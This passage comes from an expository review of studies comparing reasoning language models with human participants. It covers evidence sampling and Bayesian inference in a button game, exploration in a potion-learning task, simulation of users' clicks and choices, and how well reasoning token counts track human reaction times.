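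Bayes' rule gives the best final answer. A red result is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from an ordinary one, and a green result is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. In one 15-round game, button A showed red three times and green once, C showed red five times and green twice, and B and D showed each colour once. Multiplying the ratios gives each button a score:

A: 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17

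C: 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76

B and D: 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 each

Dividing each score by the total gives A a 44 per cent chance of being the biased button and C 29 per cent. C produced more reds, but its second green greatly lowers its score.

Guiomar and colleagues worked backwards through all 490,314 possible tallies of results to find the best way of gathering evidence. In this version of the game, the best choice is always the visible button most likely to be the biased one. A player who follows this rule and then names the most probable button is right 41.7 per cent of the time after two rounds and 83.4 per cent after 15, with an average of about 68 per cent.

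The researchers split each player's shortfall from that optimum into two parts. They calculated how often the player would have been right by drawing the best conclusion from the results the player had collected. The gap between the optimum and this figure is the sampling loss, which comes from pressing the wrong buttons. The rest of the shortfall, from this figure down to the player's actual score, is the inference loss, which comes from misjudging the results.

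Forty-six people each played 100 games in a one-hour competition. A game takes 9.5 choices on average, including the final answer, so people had less than four seconds per choice (3,600 / 950 ≈ 3.8). The study also tested 28 models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort but never with forced direct answers.

### What longer reasoning improved

The table gives results for five of the eight models, first at low effort and then at high effort. Losses are in percentage points, and the last column is 68 minus both losses.

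| | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 → 6.4 | 15.6 → 1.9 | 45.1% → 59.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 → 4.1 | 11.4 → 1.2 | 48.7% → 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 → 4.6 | 22.8 → 2.2 | 37.8% → 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6 → 4.8 | 8.8 → 2.5 | 51.6% → 60.7% |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 → 4.5 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 60.1% → 61.5% |

Across all eight models, high effort cut the inference loss by 10.9 points on average and the sampling loss by 3.0. The game described above shows how high effort could help. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote only that C had come up red twice and answered C. At high effort, it listed all 15 results, counted the reds for each button and correctly answered A. However, it compared the share of reds, 75 per cent for A and 71 per cent for C, instead of using Bayes' rule. That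 method would rank a button that showed red on its only press above one that showed red nine times out of ten, although the second button's score is about 22 times higher.

Longer reasoning also helped models benefit from longer games. At high effort, the eight models were 40 points more accurate after 15 rounds than after two, close to the 41.7 points a perfect player gains. Models restricted to a single token gained only about 3 points. These were different models from the eight, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

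The smaller gain in sampling is partly due to how the game works. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen, yet it lost only 7.3 points by doing so, which means a model that samples badly has little to gain from sampling well. The improvement still closed a little under half of the average gap between models and people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort was the only model whose sampling loss was not significantly higher than people's. Guiomar and colleagues point out that a shortage of tokens cannot explain this, since gpt-oss-20b at high effort wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per sampling round and only 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer.

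### More human-like or simply better

To compare how players arrived at their choices, the researchers fitted a behavioural model to each one. One parameter, β, describes memory. It is zero if the player weighs all results equally, positive if the player forgets early results, and negative if early results count too much. Another, κ, describes how decisively the player acts on a belief. For a player with perfect memory and no favourite button, the chance of naming button i depends on pᵢ, the probability that it is the biased one:

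P(naming i) ∝ pᵢ^κ

In the game above, a player with κ = 0 chooses at random, one with κ = 1 names A 44 per cent of the time, and one with κ = 5 names A 89 per cent of the time.

In most of the models, more reasoning moved β towards zero and raised κ. The button GPT-5 named after 15 rounds had an average probability of 52 per cent at low effort and 80 per cent at high effort. These changes brought the models' beliefs and choices closer to those of people who play well.

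But they also brought the models closer to the optimum, and a model that keeps improving will approach people and then pass them. At high effort, six of the eight models had significantly lower inference loss than people, and the other two did not differ significantly. GPT-5 ended up closer to people, going from 9.8 points worse to 3.9 points better, but gpt-oss-120b did not, going from 3.0 points worse to 3.3 points better. The fitted parameters are therefore good evidence that reasoning makes models better at using evidence, but weaker evidence that it makes them think as people do.

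Guiomar and colleagues originally called the paper *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*. The new title omits this claim, but according to the abstract, reasoning still makes models more like people in how they combine evidence and act on their beliefs. Both versions report a large gain in inference and a remaining gap in sampling, so the findings changed less than the title did. The later version replaces a near-optimal reference player with an exact optimum and refines the behavioural model. It also reports that internal activity in gpt-oss-20b tracks the beliefs that the behavioural model predicts. This is a correlation within one language model, and the study includes no comparable brain measurements from people.

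The earlier version also reported that reasoning made general-purpose models more human-like on this task than Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Despite that training, the larger Centaur model, which did not reason, did not play this game as people do. It was right less than 30 per cent of the time, while random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

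### Choosing what to learn

Molinaro and colleagues gave 175 people and five models a game about brewing potions, which left them much freer to decide what to learn next than a choice between buttons does. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. Nobody told the players which potions to pursue or that a test on all the recipes would follow.

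People mostly explored, learned several recipes and then practised them in rotation. GPT-5 at minimal effort usually found one easy recipe and repeated it. The researchers then prompted three of the models to think through each turn step by step. The table shows these models' results without and then with that prompt.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes during learning | 40% | 70% → 79% | 87% → 99% | 68% → 85% |
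| Correct recipes on the surprise test | 64% | 99% → 100% | 22% → 32% | 19% → 38% |
| Same potion as on the previous turn | 54% | 53% → 30% | 93% → 98% | 94% → 69% |
| Variety of potions chosen (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 → 1.70 | 0.12 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.73 |

Entropy is zero for a player who always chooses the same potion and 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often. People averaged 1.67, which is equivalent to dividing their turns evenly among about five potions. With reasoning, Qwen3 32B's entropy was equivalent to about two potions and GPT-5's to barely more than one. GPT-5 had become almost perfect at brewing one potion, though it had no particular reason to keep choosing it.

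Molinaro and colleagues compared each model with people on the median and spread of nine measures, making 18 comparisons per model. With the reasoning prompt, the number of significant differences rose from 9 to 12 for Gemini and from 16 to 17 for Qwen, and fell from 17 to 15 for GPT-5. Reasoning changed which differences appeared without reducing their total. People often tried ingredients in the order in which they appeared on the screen, about 13 times each on average. All three models seldom did this without the prompt and did it even less with it, which moved them further from people.

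The two modes may not be cleanly separated for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is a reasoning model, and Molinaro and colleagues report an effort setting for the main runs only for GPT-5, so Gemini may have reasoned even without being prompted to. That could help explain why it resembled people more than the other models did. The comparison is clearer for GPT-5, whose choice of goals stayed just as narrow when it reasoned more.

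### Simulated clicks

Companies that design websites and apps are interested in using models in place of test participants. In a first-click test, people see a picture of a page and a task, such as buying a product, and click where they would start. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used OpenAI's models to repeat 12 first-click studies that had included 45 tasks and 3,431 human participants. All three researchers work for UXtweak, whose testing platform supplied the studies.

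In most of the runs, the model was given a description of the participants and asked how many of them would click each part of the page. GPT-4.1, which does not reason, picked the most popular area in 71 per cent of tasks, but its overall distribution of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53 per cent. It usually gave one area the overwhelming majority of the clicks. People's clicks were spread over an average of 9.0 areas per task, compared with 5.4 for GPT-4.1.

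GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort spread its clicks over 6.5 areas, but this is probably due to the newer model rather than the reasoning. Turning reasoning off did not significantly change any of the click measures. Reasoning also had little effect on answers to the follow-up questions. It brought the multiple-choice answers very slightly closer to people's and made the written comments, which were already less varied than people's, even less varied.

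How Kuric and colleagues asked the question mattered far more. When GPT-4.1 played one participant at a time, each with a different age, education and personality, nearly all the simulated participants clicked the same area, and the distribution of clicks differed from people's in 96 per cent of tasks. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports the same clustering in other models. Even on food preferences, where no answer is correct, 96 per cent of the simulated choices went to a single option. Wu and colleagues likewise got a spread of responses closer to people's by asking models to estimate how a group would respond.

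### Predicting individual users

In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what particular people would do next, using a benchmark built from three months of activity by 200 users of a short-video platform. From a user's history, a model had to predict, for example, whether the user would like a video, how long they would watch it or what they would write to customer service.

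Turning on thinking mode hardly helped four small Qwen3 models. The average score out of 100 stayed at 30.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model, rose from 28.3 to 29.1 for the 4-billion one and from 25.3 to 26.5 for the 1.7-billion one, and fell from 22.3 to 22.0 for the smallest. Chen and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found generic justifications and guesses based on superficial patterns, with little attempt to work out the user's state of mind.

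They then trained the models to reason in a fixed order before making a prediction. The model first considers the user's background, then their recent interests, mood and fatigue, then how well the video suits them, and finally whether the decision is likely to be deliberate or random. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 41.4, slightly above the 40.5 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more expensive to run. Training on the same examples without reasoning raised it only to 31.6, and training on free-form reasoning to 34.3.

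So reasoning can help predict behaviour when training has directed it at the right questions. But the new reasoning may not resemble what the users were thinking, even though it makes better predictions. A larger model wrote the reasoning used for training, often with a hint about the right answer, and the researchers kept only the examples that reached that answer. The data also come from a single platform.

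### Steps and variety

These results may be mixed because reasoning helps a model combine evidence but can reduce the variety needed to reproduce a population's choices. In the button game, a model that can write out its reasoning can tally 15 results one at a time, whereas a model limited to one token has to combine them in a single forward pass. Now suppose that a model is simulating a population of users, 60 per cent of whom click the menu and 40 per cent the search box. If the model always chooses the menu, it will predict 60 per cent of individual clicks correctly, but none of its simulated users will click the search box. If it chooses the menu at random 60 per cent of the time, it will reproduce the split but predict only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of individual clicks correctly. Reasoning that makes the model choose the most likely option more often would therefore improve its predictions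 of individual clicks but make it worse at reproducing the split.

The part about steps has good support. Most of the models Guiomar and colleagues tested drew much better conclusions when they reasoned for longer, and the written tallies show how the extra reasoning helped. Grok 3 mini was an exception, but it fits the explanation if its low-effort reasoning was already long enough to count the results.

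The evidence on variety is weaker and mixed. In the potion game, reasoning made repeated runs of a model more alike. The standard deviation of GPT-5's learning scores fell from 0.27 to 0.02, while people's was 0.22. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulated laboratory experiments on business decisions, found that chain-of-thought often moved a Llama model's responses closer to people's, but corrected the average more than the spread. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with people on risky choices. Reasoning models tended to maximise the expected payoff and ignored whether a choice was framed as a gain or a loss, while conversational models were less rational and slightly more human-like. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematics is a major cause of this difference, so it may persist even when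 a reasoning model answers directly.

Other results suggest that reasoning does not cause the lack of variety. GPT-4.1, which does not reason, showed almost no variety when it simulated people one at a time. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, reasoning changed accuracy by no more than two points but raised the variance of Gemma 4's answers from 83 to 93 per cent of the human level. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, more reasoning slightly raised o4-mini's score (27.8 to 29.0) and slightly lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (40.8 to 39.5). Models seem to lack variety with or without reasoning, and reasoning does not reliably add it.

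Nobody has yet tested both parts of the explanation on one task. The button game would suit this test because people's success rates ranged from about 37 to 77 per cent. Researchers could ask a model to play as 46 different people at each effort setting, then check whether longer reasoning both improves its conclusions and narrows the range of success rates among the simulated players.

Variety also cannot explain Chen and colleagues' results, because their benchmark mostly scores predictions about individuals rather than the spread of a group. Their models lacked a good account of why a user acts. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) found a similar problem in predicting whether people would buy a product. The reasons people gave produced the best predictions, while reasons invented by a language model often made the predictions worse. The prompt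 in the button game contains everything the model needs to find the best answer, but a shopper's reasons are usually missing from the prompt, so a model that reasons for longer may only elaborate on a wrong guess about them.

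## Reaction times and the length of written reasoning

The length of a model's reasoning can be informative even though longer reasoning may not improve the answer. Psychologists use people's reaction times to estimate how much mental work a problem requires. A forced direct answer provides no comparable measure, because a one-token answer takes a single forward pass however hard the problem is. Reasoning models write more about some problems than others, so some researchers include them on purpose.

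### Seconds and tokens

The best-known study of this kind is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, published in PNAS in November 2025. The researchers gave people and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems, timed the people and counted the tokens in the model's reasoning. They counted tokens because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on how much reasoning it does, as MIT News reported in *The cost of thinking* (2025).

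The problems came from seven tasks, with arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words counted as two. The figures below come from two later analyses, Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (May 2026) and, for the grid puzzles, Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (June 2026).

| Task | Items | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
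| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Working out relations (if A is above B and B is above C, is A above C?) | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgments about causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |
| Grid puzzles | 400 | about 10 attempts per puzzle |

In a grid puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

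De Varda and colleagues found that, within a task, the model tended to write more tokens on the items that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 over the seven tasks, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Across tasks, the correlation between average time and average token count was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

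The second correlation is more striking but is weaker evidence, because it rests on only seven points. The tasks range from short sums to puzzles with whole grids to study, so a much cruder measure, such as the amount of material in each problem, might put them in a similar order.

Researchers who had allowed only direct answers would have found none of this. They could have compared accuracy, but they would have learned little from it on arithmetic, because the reasoning models got practically every sum right. The models still wrote more reasoning for the sums that took people longer.

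De Varda and senior researcher Fedorenko do not conclude that the model reproduces human thought. De Varda told MIT News that the written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct, and suggested that the model probably does its real computation in some form other than language. If so, the number of tokens may be a more reliable sign of how much effort a problem takes than the wording is of how the model solves it.

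### Computation or wordiness

PNAS later published three critical letters. In the most detailed, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues argued that if the reasoning tokens represent useful work, removing them should make the answers worse. They varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five. They also compared 12 addition problems with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer on the two-digit problems, but the model wrote about the same amount for both.

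Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model learned how much to write from training data in which harder problems have longer worked solutions. If so, it would write more when solving hard problems without needing the extra steps.

Their experiment is good evidence that the model didn't need much of its reasoning to get the answers right. It is weaker evidence against the correlation, which is about which problems a model spends more tokens on, whether or not it needs them. A person who checks an easy sum twice also takes longer without becoming more accurate. The letter does not mention checking whether the model worked through problems in its visible reply after its separate reasoning was removed, as many models do when asked for direct answers.

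Other work suggests that models write more than they need to. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on the recorded steps of A*, an algorithm that searches for the shortest path. The length of the models' output was only loosely related to the complexity of the problem. This result may not apply to DeepSeek-R1, because the small transformers learned from an algorithm's records, while DeepSeek-R1 learned largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

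The other two letters were about interpretation. According to Hu and Wang's summary of the exchange, Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car to argue that two things can behave alike but work differently. Y. Hu argued that the written text may help a model produce its next words without describing the computation behind them.

De Varda and colleagues replied to all three. They argued that the correlation is real and needs explaining, but did not claim it proves that people and models follow the same procedure. They also pointed out that written reasoning can predict how long people take even if it is not an accurate record. These replies are sensible, and they limit the claim to how well the model fits human data, leaving open whether it works as people do.

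### An effort setting that changed little

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between times and tokens depends on how much a model reasons. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on the same tasks without the grid puzzles, which they regard as visual rather than verbal. For each model, task and effort level they calculated

r = correlation(log tokens, log reaction time)

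The logarithms make the measure depend on ratios, so a rise from 100 to 200 tokens counts the same as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task, but hardly changed with effort. They averaged about 0.52 at low effort and 0.51 at high effort. The correlation across tasks stayed at 0.89.

The models did not reason for much longer at high effort, which makes this result less impressive. Token counts were almost identical at all three levels on arithmetic and differed only modestly on the other tasks. Hu and Wang point out that an unchanged match is uninformative if the setting fails to change the length of the reasoning. Their statistical test was also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as probable if effort has no effect as if it has one, short of the factor of three that researchers usually treat as moderate evidence.

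Hu and Wang interpret the setting as a cap on length and think training has already determined how many tokens each problem gets. That may be right for easy problems. But the setting considerably changed these models' reasoning in the previous section's button game, a task that rewards it. Hu and Wang's result doesn't show how such a change would affect the match.

Hu and Wang's more useful evidence comes from comparing easier and harder arithmetic problems. The contrasts were addition and subtraction, problems without and with a carry, two numbers and three, and one digit and two. With two models and two formats, this made 16 comparisons at each effort level. The harder problems produced more tokens in all 16 at low and medium effort and in 15 at high effort. Hu and Wang add these up to 47 out of 48, but the three rounds nearly repeat one another, since effort barely changed the output.

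The comparison of carries is the most specific. A carry slowed people down significantly when the sum was written in digits but not when it was in words, and gpt-oss-120b's token counts showed the same difference. A general habit of writing more about anything that looks hard would not easily explain this. But a carry also adds a step to a written solution, so a model that imitates worked examples might write a few more tokens for each carry, whether or not it needs them.

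Distillation trains one model on another's written reasoning. In a study by Y. Hu and colleagues, which Hu and Wang cite, the average correlation with people's times was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for the distilled ones. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the match, the distilled models should have matched people's times more closely. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to the match, but distilled models are often smaller, which could also weaken it.

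### Separating thinking from reading

A long problem takes longer to read, and a model may write more about it because there is more to discuss. Hu and Wang's formula does not account for this. Arthur (September 2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that problem length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with people's times, and removed its effect before comparing people with models.

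Each of Arthur's items gives the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur chose this kind of problem because its logical form doesn't show how hard it is, whereas a model can learn that certain types of syllogism are hard and write more about them.

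The 120 participants had no time limit but were told to answer as quickly as they could while remaining accurate. The models' prompt included a similar instruction. Each participant answered 40 of the 160 items, and the whole session took 9.2 minutes on average, or less than 14 seconds per item.

After the adjustment for length, all seven reasoning models still wrote more about the items that took people longer. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model, had a correlation of 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training a model to reason may therefore add less to the correlation with human reaction times than letting it write out its reasoning. Because DeepSeek-V3 also wrote out its reasoning,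 it can't substitute for a direct-answer condition.

When Arthur ran gpt-oss-20b 25 times per item with some randomness in its choice of words, the correlation between its average token count and human times was 0.55, compared with 0.41 from a single run without randomness. Arthur's explanation is that randomness lets the model explore different lines of reasoning. A simpler possibility is that averaging removes noise. Each human time was an average over about 30 people, so an average of 25 runs is a fairer counterpart than a single run, and single-run studies may have understated the correlation.

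People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The match extends to problems without a correct answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, found that the reasoning effort of three leading models predicted how long people took to make content moderation decisions. Both people and models put in more effort when the cases did not differ on the most important features, which left less to base a decision on.

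### When people stop and when models stop

Reaction times and token counts can correlate across problems even when people and models behave differently during an attempt. Suppose that people take 20 seconds over an easy puzzle and 60 over a hard one, while a model writes 1,000 tokens for the easy puzzle and 4,000 for the hard one. Both measures are higher for the hard puzzle. But the people who fail it might give up after 40 seconds, while the model's failed attempts might run to 6,000 tokens of fruitless searching.

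Han-yu Wang calls the first kind of agreement "difficulty registration". Wang uses "deliberation allocation" for the way further work is distributed once a problem proves difficult. To study deliberation allocation, Wang reanalysed the data released by de Varda and colleagues, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Hard problems take longer and produce more failures, so comparing attempts across different problems would make long attempts look less successful.

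The table converts Wang's estimates into percentages. Each figure shows how much longer or shorter successful attempts were than failed ones, with people and models analysed separately.

| | People | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive judgments | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the grid puzzles, the models wrote more about the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30, so puzzles that were hard for people tended somewhat to be hard for the models too. But people who succeeded had spent more time than people who failed, whereas models that failed had written more than models that succeeded. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that models deliberate like people.

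The contrast is best supported on the grid puzzles. The intuitive judgments show a similar pattern, but the 11 per cent difference among people could be chance. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer in both groups. When Wang analysed both groups together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, but each model had made only five to eight errors.

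Even where people took longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, the difference has other possible explanations. Some people may have tried harder, which would make them both slower and more successful. Wang could not check this because the data do not identify individuals. People also had to draw their answers, so part of their "thinking time" was spent drawing. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Accounting for the number of changes cut the time difference between successful and failed attempts by about half.

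The model data are also limited because each model tried each puzzle only once. The comparison is therefore between models that solved a puzzle and models that did not, rather than between one model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. Successes were also rare. QwQ-32B failed 380 of 400 puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 failed 237 of the 298 for which it gave a scorable answer.

Wang offers an explanation based on the value of continuing. Let V(s) be how good an answer the solver could expect to give by stopping in state s, and let κ be the cost of one more step. Going on is worthwhile when

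expected V(next state) − V(current state) − κ > 0

People who see no way forward on a puzzle stop, because continuing takes effort and is unlikely to help. A model may keep going because it has learned to treat another step as promising even when it is not, or because its training rewarded long output for its own sake. Some of the text fits this account. Compared with successful reasoning of the same length, failed reasoning about the grid puzzles contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually", and failed reasoning about relations contained more repetition.

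Wang proposes to test whether a model needs all of its reasoning by randomly assigning different token limits to repeated attempts at the same problem and measuring how often the model succeeds at each limit. If accuracy stops rising as the reasoning gets longer, the extra tokens don't improve it. Gong and colleagues took a step toward this by limiting tokens on theory-of-mind questions. Until someone runs the full experiment, a high token count could mean that a model needed the steps or only that it failed to stop.

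### Signs of difficulty in sentences and direct answers

Token counts can track human difficulty even when difficulty is measured by accuracy instead of reaction time. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a false interpretation, with how often people understood them. The correlation was −0.54, so the model tended to write more about sentences that people more often got wrong. The correlation was −0.60 for the control sentences, which don't mislead readers in this way.

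Judging by the control figure, the model seems to write more about sentences that are hard for any reason, including an implausible event or a confusing question. Abandoning a false interpretation is therefore unlikely to fully explain the extra tokens in the garden-path figure. DeepSeek-R1 also writes at length about simple sentences, so differences in length are more informative than the length itself.

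Even without written reasoning, a model's output can show which items are hard, because a single forward pass can put nearly all the probability on one answer for an easy item and spread it over several for a hard one. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people and models reason better when the content of a problem supports the logic. They found that the models' confidence, measured by the probabilities they gave the possible answers, was associated with how long people took to respond.

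Their results also show how differences between people can affect a comparison. In the Wason selection task, participants must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. People did poorly overall, even with realistic rules, but slower responders did better than chance on realistic rules, though not on arbitrary ones. An average over all participants would hide this group. The extra time may have helped them, or they may have been more careful people who would have done well anyway. Several models also did better on realistic rules, so a model can show this pattern even though it cannot take extra time.

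Researchers who exclude written reasoning therefore lose token counts as a measure related to human time, but they keep the model's uncertainty when it answers directly. Token counts may not be the better measure. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, one model's direct answers predicted human accuracy better than the length of another model's reasoning did. Repeating the analysis with reaction times instead of accuracy would show whether token counts provide any information about human effort that a model's uncertainty does not. They might add very little if a model simply writes more when its direct answer would be uncertain.

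### When the steps are visual

People's reaction times can also identify tasks that need more steps than a model can take. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, mentioned in the first section, used these times to estimate how much a visual task depends on step-by-step processing. It tested vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images as well as text, on recognising geometric patterns, counting objects and judging whether one shape is a rotated version of another. The longer people took, the less accurate the models were and the further they fell behind people.

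The study tested written reasoning as a remedy and still concluded that current models have a basic limitation in step-by-step processing tied to the image. People do these tasks partly by looking at the picture again or mentally rotating a shape, and a written sentence cannot always replace those steps. A model that has miscounted overlapping objects can write at length about the wrong number, so its token count may rise with people's reaction times even though it is not doing the work that takes people so long.
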